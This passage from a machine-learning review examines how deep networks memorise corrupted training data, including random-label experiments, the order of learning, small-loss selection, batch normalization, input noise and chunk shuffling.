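Konstantinov and Lampert estimate the discrepancy for two classes by inverting the source's labels, merging the source with the reference set and training one classifier on the result. The discrepancy is 1 minus the lowest achievable sum of the error rates on the two parts. If the source is clean, its inverted labels contradict the reference set, so the errors add up to about 1 and the discrepancy is near zero. If the source's labels were already inverted, one classifier can fit both parts and the discrepancy is 1. This works for the linear classifiers they use. A deep network that can memorise any labels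 would also fit the contradictory mixture, so every source would appear to have a discrepancy near 1.

### Order of learning and damaged inputs

The theorems on tolerant losses and loss correction describe the best possible model, but not how training approaches it. In practice, when training stops can matter as much as the loss. Stephenson and colleagues trained networks for up to 1,000 epochs on images with partly permuted labels. Early on, the networks assigned many of the images with permuted labels to their true class. Later they memorised the false labels, and test accuracy fell. Resetting the last few layers to their state at an earlier epoch restored much of the lost accuracy.

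Stephenson and colleagues trace this order of learning to the first training steps. Correctly labelled pictures of one class share features and push the parameters in a common direction, while examples with permuted labels contribute little. Wrongly labelled examples therefore still have a high loss at that stage, which explains why small-loss selection can work. This also suggests that early training offers less protection when several sources give all their examples the same wrong label, because those examples push the parameters in a common direction too.

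Noise-tolerant losses do not prevent memorisation late in training. Hu and Ma trained models on CIFAR-100 with two established robust losses and found that, under several kinds of noise, accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off or declines.

The transition matrix T does not describe input corruption. If an experimenter replaces every picture with noise and keeps its label, T is the identity and the share of wrong labels is zero, although the source has become useless. The discrepancy does reflect this damage, because it depends on inputs and labels together. In the balanced two-class case, a source of pure noise has a discrepancy of 1/2, the same as shuffled labels. But if milder noise leaves each picture recognisable and yet unlike any clean one, a rich enough class H contains a classifier that is right on every clean picture and wrong on every noisy one. The discrepancy is then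 1, as high as for inverted labels, even though a model could learn correct answers from the noisy pictures.

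## Experiments that train networks on fully corrupted data

A network that can memorise a whole training set can also memorise every error in it. To find out how much networks can memorise, researchers corrupted entire datasets and checked whether training still succeeded. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on pictures with completely random labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. Researchers later studied the order in which networks fit clean and corrupted examples, and which layers memorise them.

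### Random labels and random pixels

Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of CIFAR-10:

| Version | Labels | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | correct | unchanged |
| Partially corrupted labels | each redrawn with probability p | unchanged |
| Random labels | all redrawn | unchanged |
| Shuffled pixels | correct | one permutation for every image, including the test images |
| Random pixels | correct | a different permutation for each image |
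| Gaussian | correct | normal random numbers with the dataset's mean and variance |

The Gaussian version replaces each image with noise, and the random pixels version is chunk shuffling with one-pixel blocks. The shuffled pixels version is much milder because it applies the same permutation to every image, so each position still corresponds to the same original pixel location. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it loses nothing it could have used. A convolutional network detects patterns in small patches, which the permutation breaks up.

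The table gives the results for random labels, next to the test accuracy of the same networks trained on true labels. None of these runs used data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
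| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 10.1% | 82.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Every network trained on random labels scored about 10% on the test set, which is chance with ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had not retuned any training settings for the random labels. With partially corrupted labels, the networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the level increased.

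Memorisation on this scale needs surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n different inputs with d numbers each. The construction projects every input onto a single line, so that input i becomes a number xᵢ, and sorts the numbers. It then places one threshold bⱼ just below each number and computes:

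c(x) = w₁ max(x − b₁, 0) + … + w_n max(x − b_n, 0)

The smallest number exceeds only the first threshold, so w₁ alone determines its output. The next number exceeds two thresholds, so w₂ can correct whatever w₁ produces there. Choosing the remaining weights in the same way sets every output to any desired value. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, which makes 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training also finds weights that fit.

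Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, then fell quickly. The network could memorise the random labels because they stayed fixed from one epoch to the next. If an experimenter redrew them every epoch, the loss on the corrupted examples would stay high throughout training.

Networks began to converge sooner on random pixels and Gaussian inputs than on random labels. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because such inputs lie further apart than natural pictures of the same category. If the d values in each picture have mean zero and variance one, the distance between two pictures is √(2d(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their pixels. Two pictures of pure noise, with a correlation near zero, lie about 69 apart, while two similar photographs with a correlation of 0.9 lie about 22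 apart. To give the two photographs different labels, the network has to change its answer over a much shorter distance.

Networks can therefore memorise data with damaged inputs more easily than data with damaged labels, even when the input damage destroys all the useful content. This only hints at how networks behave in tests with corrupted sources, because Zhang and colleagues trained on each kind of damage separately and did not mix noise images with clean ones.

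### Capacity, generalization and robustness

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, preliminary paper, August 2026) re-examines what the random-label result implies. In classical learning theory, a model works on new data because it comes from a set of models with limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. For every model in such a set, the error on a large enough training sample is close to the error on new data.

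Random-label experiments count against defending this explanation for large networks by arguing that training reaches only a small, simple part of all the models a network could represent. Random labels force the error on new data to about 90%. If the reachable models formed a simple set, the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that even the models training can reach do not form a simple set. The same networks still classify natural images well.

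According to newer explanations, training selects the simplest of the many models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model with its accuracy on new data. Simplicity also depends on how the model is described. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet they can fit arbitrarily complicated labellings. Zhang and colleagues' results give the objection some support. For linear models, gradient descent finds the solution whose parameters have the smallest norm, a measure of their overall size. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of this solution from about 220 to 390, while its test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

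These results are consistent with the classical theory. Its guarantees cover every possible distribution of data, so a network can lack a guarantee and still do well on the distributions that occur in practice.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also give a simple bound for noisy data. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of q, a model that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least q between training error and true error. For example, if 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are random, about 36% of all labels are wrong, and a model that fits them all has a gap of at least 36 percentage points. This assumes that the labels of the new data contain the same corruption, so the bound does not limit the model's accuracy on a clean test set.

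Training on fully corrupted data is useful for studying capacity, the speed of fitting, and how training settings affect memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay stopped their small AlexNet from converging on random labels. But when every label is random, no method can beat chance on the clean test set, so the experiment cannot be used to rank robust methods. The data contain no reliable examples to select by small loss and no good sources to weight more heavily. A setting that prevents memorisation of 50,000 random labels may also prevent a network from learning the unusual but correct examples in its six good sources. Testing for this requires a mix of clean and corrupted data.

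### Which examples a network fits first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared random labels with Gaussian inputs and also mixed each with clean data. They used fully connected networks on handwritten digits and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

One experiment trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, these counts would differ only by chance, and this was the case for Gaussian inputs. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels on real pictures, the counts differed less than with real data but more than chance would produce. The pictures still resemble one another, so a network can use shared patterns even when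 the labels are meaningless.

*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) complicates the finding for Gaussian inputs, because it reports that networks trained on pure noise could still learn to some extent instead of only memorising. Its result is not directly comparable with that of Arpit and colleagues, since it defines memorisation as discovering patterns unrelated to the labels, while they define it as whatever networks do when trained on noise.

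The evidence on what networks learn first comes from mixed datasets, in which Arpit and colleagues replaced the labels or the inputs of 20% to 80% of the training examples with noise. With random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. They also measured the share of images whose predicted class changes when pixel values are altered by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. This share rose sharply as the network moved from learning real patterns to fitting noise, which suggests that its decision boundaries were becoming more complicated. They conclude that networks learn simple patterns first. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection applies here too, because this measure of complexity describes a single model. The experiments show the order of learning, but calling the early patterns simple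 does not explain why they carry over to new images.

For noisy inputs, Arpit and colleagues report lower validation accuracy but not the same early peak. These examples have correct labels, so memorising them need not undo what the network has learned from clean pictures. Larger networks gave the best validation accuracy on digits with noisy examples and on CIFAR-10 with noisy inputs. Arpit and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relation between network size and accuracy.

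A validation curve is indirect evidence, because it does not show which training examples the network has fitted at each point in training. Stephenson and colleagues permuted half the labels and tracked the permuted and unpermuted examples separately. The networks took more epochs to fit the permuted examples, but once accuracy on them began to rise, it rose quickly. The change from learning to memorising can therefore be fairly abrupt.

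### Why random errors come later

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this order in much the same way as Stephenson and colleagues, and adds that the gradients of noisy examples may partly cancel. A calculation for the first training step shows how. With cross-entropy, an example pushes the score of its recorded label up by 1 − p, where p is that label's predicted probability, and pushes the score of every other class down by that class's predicted probability. Suppose the network initially gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and 2,000 of 5,000 cat pictures have random labels.

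The 3,000 clean pictures push the "cat" score up by 3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700 units and every other score down by 300. Among the other 2,000 pictures, each class appears about 200 times. These pictures push each class's score up by 200 × 0.9 = 180 and down by 1,800 × 0.1 = 180, so on average they have no effect on features common to all cats.

The cancellation disappears if all 2,000 wrong labels are "dog". Those pictures then raise the "dog" score by 1,800, two-thirds as much as the clean pictures raise the "cat" score.

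### The assumption behind small-loss selection

Small-loss selection, which a later section compares with other methods, relies on networks learning clean patterns first. Arpit and colleagues show that this happens on average, but they do not propose a selection method. Small-loss selection also requires individual clean examples to have lower losses than corrupted ones, which their result does not establish.

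How well they separate depends on the corruption. The table is for an idealised network that has learned how often each label occurs for cat pictures but has not yet memorised any particular picture. There are ten classes, and the loss is −log p.

| Corruption | Network's prediction for a cat | Loss if labelled "cat" | Loss if wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, 40% | 64% cat, 4% each other class | 0.45 | 3.22 |
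| One label per source, four of ten sources, all different and none "cat" | 60% cat, 10% each for four classes | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| One label, "dog", for all four sources | 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Class flipping from cat to dog, 40% | 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Class flipping from cat to dog, 60% | 40% cat, 60% dog | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Random labels are the easiest to detect by loss, which is about seven times as high for wrong labels as for correct ones. Label shuffling in a large source with balanced classes gives nearly the same figures. When all the bad sources use the same label, the difference in loss shrinks to 0.41, and ordinary variation between easy and hard pictures could hide it. Above 50% class flipping, wrong labels have the lower loss, so a small-loss method would keep them and discard the correct ones. The order of losses may also differ for real annotation errors,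 because people tend to mislabel ambiguous pictures.

The same calculation applies to ARFL and LAP, which detect sources with a high loss. With random labels in four of ten sources, the average loss is about 2.9 in a bad source and 0.45 in a good one. If all four bad sources use only the label "dog", the averages are about 0.8 and 0.5. Dog pictures contribute nothing to either average, because all of them are labelled "dog". Even this smaller difference is reliable when averaged over thousands of examples, as long as the network has not memorised the bad source.

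When noise replaces the input pictures entirely, a network can easily tell the noise from photographs. Until it memorises the noise pictures, it can do no better on them than give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3. The loss on clean pictures soon falls well below this. Small-loss selection would therefore reject the noise pictures, and should, even though their labels are correct. Milder noise leaves the pictures recognisable but harder to classify, so their loss stays higher for some time, and a method that rejects them loses usable data.

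### What the layers learn from random labels

Networks can still learn something useful from images with random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on one set of images with random labels, gave them a new output layer and then trained them on a different set. In one experiment, they pretrained a VGG16-style network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained it on 25,000 others. Pretraining made the second stage faster, both with real labels and with a new set of random ones.

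Part of the speed gain from pretraining could come from larger parameters, because training with cross-entropy tends to increase their scale, which changes the effective size of later training steps. Maennel and colleagues therefore shrank each layer back to its original overall size after pretraining, and the speed gain remained.

Maennel and colleagues trace much of this effect to the first layer. Small patches of natural images vary more in some directions than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ more in overall brightness than in fine texture. The main directions of variation are called principal components. Maennel and colleagues prove that, after training on random labels, the first-layer weights have on average the same principal components as the data. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a normal distribution with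 mean zero and that the starting weights have no preferred direction. Since the labels are random, only the data can single out a direction. On CIFAR-10 images, they measured close alignment between the principal components of the weights and those of the data, with both random and true labels.

To test whether this alignment explains the faster training, they replaced the trained filters of a small convolutional network with random ones that had the same principal components and the same spread along each. This recovered almost all of the speedup. They then extended the idea to deeper layers, computing the filters from the images without training on any labels. With three layers initialised this way, test accuracy on real labels was 40% after 100 training steps, compared with 31% from standard initialisation. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

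Pretraining on random labels can also slow later learning. The VGG network trained faster after pretraining with five random classes, but more slowly after pretraining with 50. The 50-class pretraining also used larger starting weights and fewer epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes. In both cases, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower than without pretraining.

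Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the later layers. Many units in those layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to almost all images as soon as the second stage began. These units output zero when their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so it cannot recover. Widening one layer of a small network from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the problem. In a large random search over settings, pretraining very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. But in one group of ImageNet experiments, only the ResNet-18 networks benefited. Maennel and colleagues had not rescaled those networks, so parameter growth may account for some of the gain.

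Stephenson and colleagues found a similar division between layers in networks trained on a mix of correct and permuted labels. Even after a network had memorised the permuted labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled pictures by their true class, and only the last layers grouped them by their false labels.

These results suggest that a source with random labels can still help a network's early layers, and that a method loses this benefit if it gives the source zero weight. Maennel and colleagues did not test this directly, because they trained on random and real labels one after the other. Replacing the inputs with independent Gaussian noise offers no such benefit, because the noise varies equally in all directions and filters that align with it have no preferred direction, as at the start of training.

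### Batch normalization and the speed of memorisation

Some layers speed up memorisation. A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales the signals inside a network so that they have mean zero and variance one within each mini-batch, then multiplies them by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) compared networks with and without these layers on four image datasets in which a minority of examples had flipped labels or came from a different distribution.

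Doan and colleagues found that, across five architectures, networks with batch normalization fitted more of the flipped labels than networks without it, whether compared after the same amount of training or at the same test loss. With mislabelled examples at 5% of the number of clean ones, the loss on the wrong labels also fell towards zero much faster in LeNet, a small convolutional network, when it used batch normalization. Batch normalization is not necessary for memorisation, though, since Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network fitted random labels perfectly with or without it.

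Doan and colleagues explain the speed with a simplified model of one channel and one outlier in a batch of B examples. The outlier's signal lies t standard deviations from the batch mean, and the network already classifies the other examples well. If the outlier's input has little in common with theirs, batch normalization multiplies the progress per step towards fitting it by approximately:

(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

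σ is the standard deviation of the signals before normalization. With γ/σ = 1.5, t = 5 and B = 256, each step makes about 1.8 times as much progress. The ratio γ/σ tends to grow during training because examples the network has not yet fitted raise γ, while the ordinary examples mostly determine σ. In tests, penalizing this ratio reduced accuracy on the corrupted labels from 100% to mostly 0%, while accuracy on the other examples stayed close to 100%.

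The derivation applies better to a rare, unusual input than to a corrupted source. If 40% of the training examples have wrong labels, a batch of 256 contains about 100 of them, and a mislabelled cat picture does not necessarily produce an extreme signal. The measured difference in speed still matters for robust training, because small-loss selection and loss-based source weighting probably have less time to find the errors in a network with batch normalization. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to use the same normalization layers for both.

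## What Gaussian noise and chunk shuffling remove from the input

If an experimenter adds noise to a picture of a cat and keeps the label "cat", the label is correct, so correcting labels can't repair the damage. Unlike a random label, which carries no information about the class, a noisy or shuffled picture can keep much of what identifies a cat, so the example may still be useful for training. The best response may therefore be to keep training on a damaged source, at least for a while.

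*AUGLOSS* (Otstot, Yang and colleagues, 2022) separates the distribution of inputs, q(x), from the distribution of labels for a given input, q(y | x). It treats label errors as changes to q(y | x) and damaged inputs as changes to q(x). Strong input noise blurs this distinction because it can make unchanged labels look random to the model. If a noisy picture is equally likely to have started as a cat or a dog, half of such pictures are labelled "cat" and half "dog".

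Otstot and colleagues describe the standard test of robustness to damaged inputs as training on clean pictures and testing on damaged ones. Corrupted-source experiments do the reverse. A network can fail on damaged test pictures even when the information needed to classify them is still there. In *PatchShuffle Regularization* (2017), Kang, Dong and colleagues turned each pixel in pictures of handwritten digits black or white with a probability of 50%. A network trained on clean digits misclassified 78.4% of the damaged test digits, but the same type of network misclassified 10.0% after training on equally damaged digits.

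### The signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variation in the picture with the variation in the noise. If the pixel values have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the ratio is:

SNR = s²/σ²

On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation s of about 0.25, so noise with σ = 1 gives a ratio of 0.25², or about 0.06. Many programs first standardize the pixels by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes s = 1, and the same noise then gives a ratio of 1, which is 16 times as high. The table gives this ratio for noise settings from earlier sections, assuming the same spread of pixel values throughout.

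| Noise | Pixel scale | s | σ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, variance 0.7, as in ARFL | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | standardized | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole numbers from −64 to 64, as in LAP's ImageNet test | 0 to 255 | 64 | 37 | 2.9 |

A description of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 is incomplete unless it gives the pixel scale. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is at most 0.25 at this noise level.

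The signal-to-noise ratio for single pixels understates how much of the larger shapes survives. Averaging over an 8 × 8 block reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.125. If the average brightness of such blocks has a standard deviation of 0.2, their signal-to-noise ratio is (0.2/0.125)², or about 2.6. A CIFAR-10 picture with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.06 per pixel would still contain a legible 4 × 4 thumbnail.

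Experimenters often force the noisy values back into the original range. One method, clipping, sets everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. With σ = 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 has a 31% chance of becoming pure black and the same chance of becoming pure white. The original brightness now mostly affects the odds of white against black. A pixel of 0.9 averages 0.65 after clipping, and a pixel of 0.1 averages 0.35. Clipping shrinks the noise as well as the contrast, so the ratio of image variance to noise variance falls only slightly, from about 0.06 to 0.05.

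Linear rescaling divides the picture and the noise by the same number, so it reduces contrast but leaves the ratio of picture to noise unchanged. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and after noise with σ = 1 is added, the largest and smallest typically lie about 7 apart. Rescaling that range to 0 to 1 reduces a brightness difference of 0.8 to about 0.11. Li and colleagues rescale in ARFL after adding their noise, so their corrupted clients may supply pictures that are noisy and have much less contrast than the clean test pictures.

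### Small noise as a smoothness penalty

Input noise can also improve a model. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a small amount of noise to the inputs during training has nearly the same effect as penalizing the model for steep changes in its output.

Let y(x) be the model's output and t the target, for example 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. Each time the program uses the picture, it adds fresh noise ξ, with mean zero and variance σ² in every pixel, independently. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives:

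y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The next step is to insert this into the squared error and average over the noise. Single factors ξᵢ average to zero. So do products ξᵢξⱼ of different pixels, while ξᵢ² averages to σ². Up to terms of order σ², the result is:

average error ≈ (y − t)² + σ² Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + σ² (y − t) Σ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

With enough data, the best output is close to the average target for each input, so y − t averages to nearly zero and the last term almost disappears. That leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty of σ² times the squared slope of the output. The penalty is smaller for models whose outputs change little when the pixels change little. For a linear model, the second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact at any noise level, and the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared weights.

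For other models, the approximation is inaccurate when the noise is large. With σ = 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about √3072, or 55, whereas two unrelated pictures are about 20 apart. The slope and curvature at the original picture are of little use for predicting the model's output that far away.

Under squared error, the best prediction for a noisy picture z is exactly a weighted average of the training pictures' targets, with the weight of picture xᵢ proportional to exp(−|z − xᵢ|²/2σ²). As σ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the prediction for each class approaches that class's share of the data, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. But σ = 1 is far from this limit. If two training pictures are 20 apart and this noise is added to one of them, that picture's weight is typically about e²⁰⁰ times the other's, because weak evidence from 3,072 input values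 adds up. At σ = 10 the typical factor is only e². So even very noisy pictures can keep a lot of information, although a small network may be unable to extract it or apply it to clean pictures.

A corrupted source also differs from Bishop's setting in that only some examples are noisy, and the experimenter may add the noise once and leave it fixed. If the noise is fixed, the network can memorise it, as it can memorise fixed random labels.

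Kang and colleagues used a related method, PatchShuffle, to improve training. It rearranges the pixels inside small patches and leaves the patches in place, the reverse of chunk shuffling. Applied to a random 5% of pictures, with patches of 2 × 2 pixels, it reduced the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.33% to 5.66%. This was the best of 30 settings by test error, so it probably overstates the benefit slightly. With only 9,000 training pictures, the error fell from 22.1% to 18.2%. But when they shuffled 3 × 3 patches in 30% of pictures, the error on the full dataset rose to 7.17%, so PatchShuffle can help or harm depending on how strong the shuffling is and how often it is applied.

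### Why replacing the picture may do less harm

In the main comparison by Capstick and colleagues, ordinary training lost less accuracy to input replacement than to added noise on all three image datasets, although on one of them the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Replacement might be expected to do more harm, because it removes all information about the class from the image.

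A possible explanation is that the network fits noise and photographs separately, since they are easy to tell apart. Suppose the pixel values have variance one and neighbouring pixels in a photograph have a correlation of 0.9. The squared difference between neighbours then averages 0.2, compared with 2 in pure noise. A single filter that subtracts one pixel from the next can separate the two if the size of its output is averaged over the picture. The network could then predict the overall class frequencies for noise, later memorise individual noise squares, and leave the features it uses for photographs largely unchanged. Pictures with added noise would interfere more because they use those same features. Arpit and colleagues suspect that larger networks can fit noisy inputs without disturbing what they have learned from other data, which is consistent with this explanation.

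This is a hypothesis, and the accuracy figures may have other explanations. For instance, adding noise to standardized pixels raises their variance from 1 to 2, while replacing them with noise leaves it at 1. Larger inputs can produce larger training steps.

To test this directly, an experimenter could first train a control network on the clean sources alone. If the network fits the noise separately, adding the replaced sources to the training data should barely lower accuracy. The experimenter could then make the noise harder to recognise by giving it the same correlations between neighbouring pixels as photographs have. If easy separation protects the network, accuracy should now fall. The experimenter could also switch off the units that respond mainly to noise and measure whether accuracy on photographs stays the same.

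### Chunk shuffling on a 32 × 32 picture

The block size determines what chunk shuffling destroys. A 32 × 32 picture has 1,984 pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. Cutting the picture into square blocks and shuffling them usually separates two touching pixels if a cut runs between them.

| Block size | Blocks | Possible orders | Neighbouring pairs cut | Pixels expected to stay in place |
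|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 24 | 3% | 25% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 2 × 10¹³ | 10% | 6% |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 10⁸⁹ | 23% | 1.6% |
| 2 × 2 | 256 | 10⁵⁰⁷ | 48% | 0.4% |
| 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 10²⁶⁴⁰ | 100% | 0.1% |

With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, a cat's ear may stay intact, but its position relative to the eyes is lost. With blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, little remains beyond colours and the finest edges. On average, a random shuffle leaves one block in place, however many blocks there are, and with four blocks it leaves one picture in 24 unchanged.

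Capstick and colleagues shuffle chunks along the first axis of the input, the second, or both. Shuffling along one axis moves whole strips and does less damage than shuffling along both. For example, shuffling four horizontal strips of an image separates only 5% of neighbouring pixel pairs and keeps every row intact.

The type of network matters too. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can still detect an ear that has moved. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so a moved ear is a new pattern to it. This may explain why, in the LAP results under ordinary training, chunk shuffling was the least harmful of the six corruptions for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the second most harmful, after random labels, for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. However, the gaps on Fashion-MNIST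 were small, and a larger share of the sources was corrupted.

### Recognition without the overall layout

A classifier can do well on photographs without using their layout. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a standard network, ResNet-50, so that each of its final features depends on only one small patch of a 224 × 224 photograph. The modified network, a BagNet, scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 × 17 pixels. The BagNets succeeded partly by using telling details, and often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

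Networks that can use an image's layout do not always depend on it. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but not the arrangement of larger parts. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled photographs much harder to recognize.

Newer experiments that actually shuffled blocks are less reassuring. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into grids, shuffled the blocks, and tested networks that had been trained on intact pictures. By their measures, a 6 × 6 grid preserved all the fine detail but only about a fifth of the edge structure. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 human volunteers retained with this grid.

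| Classifier | Accuracy retained, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65% |
| People | 76% |

With a 3 × 3 grid, the basic ResNet-50 retained 83%. The models in the two ResNet-50 rows have the same design, so training accounts for much of the weakness. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so the figures may not hold for harder pictures.

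The 28% looks inconsistent with the BagNet results, since the blocks of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the patches a BagNet needs. The false borders between blocks are a likely reason. A window of 33 × 33 pixels lies entirely inside one block in only about 3% of its positions on the shuffled picture, compared with about 44% for a 3 × 3 grid. In all other positions, it covers fragments that don't belong together. Shuffling therefore adds misleading local detail as well as removing the layout, which would lower a BagNet's accuracy too.

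Vision transformers provide a check on this explanation. These networks divide a picture into patches, typically 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and exchange information between all of them. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that these transformers kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks when the test pictures were shuffled. Accuracy was highest when the shuffled blocks matched the network's patches, because shuffling then moved the patches without cutting through them. A transformer without position codes, the numbers that mark where each patch came from, kept its accuracy even better under shuffling.

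All these tests shuffle pictures after training, whereas a corrupted source supplies shuffled pictures during training and the network is tested on intact ones. The tests suggest that a network can still learn local features from such a source, but they do not measure how well. Results from large photographs also transfer poorly to CIFAR-10. Scaled down to a 32 × 32 picture, a BagNet's 33-pixel patch would be only about five pixels wide. The subject of the pictures also matters. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images rely more on texture, which chunk shuffling largely preserves.

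### One permutation or a new one for each picture

Applying the same permutation to every picture, including the test set, loses no information, but as with Zhang and colleagues' shuffled pixels, it can still hinder networks that rely on neighbouring pixels. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels in the same way in every picture reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet by 25.2%. The swaps scattered each patch's pixels among other patches. Removing the transformer's position codes left the patches intact and reduced accuracy by only 1.6%.

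Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* that a full transformer treats every order of whole patches alike, but many versions designed for long inputs use shortcuts that make them sensitive to patch order. They improved accuracy by up to 3.01% on ImageNet and 13.35% on a set of satellite images by learning a better order.

A fixed permutation creates a different problem when only one source has it, as with Konstantinov and Lampert's "shuffled features". A linear classifier trained on that source alone could do as well as before by permuting its weights. When the source is mixed with clean data, the same weight applies to two unrelated features.

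If each picture gets a new permutation, a network cannot learn a single reversal that works for all of them. With few blocks, though, the same orders recur. Among 20,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures cut into four blocks, each of the 24 possible orders occurs about 830 times, so a network could learn all of them. With 16 blocks, two pictures will almost never share an order. LAP's definition of chunk shuffling allows either one fixed permutation or a new one for each picture.

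### Shuffled words

Word order in text corresponds to layout in pictures. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on books and Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled the words in each sentence so that no word stayed in its original position. For another, they kept some runs of four words together and shuffled the pieces. For a third, they used words drawn at random according to their frequency. They then trained each model further on individual tasks, using normal text.

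| Task | Normal text | Four-word runs shuffled | Words shuffled | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrases with many shared words (PAWS) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Choosing the right verb form, no further training | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

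Shuffling the words lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. Knowing which words occur together apparently helped the models far more than knowing their order. The large drop was in choosing between singular and plural verbs, a task where guessing scores 50%. For that task, the models had no later chance to learn word order from normal text.

In an additional experiment, the closest parallel to a corrupted source, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the task's training sentences but tested on normal ones. Accuracy hardly changed on recognising duplicate questions or deciding whether a sentence answers a question. It fell most on PAWS, on a small test of logical inference, and on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

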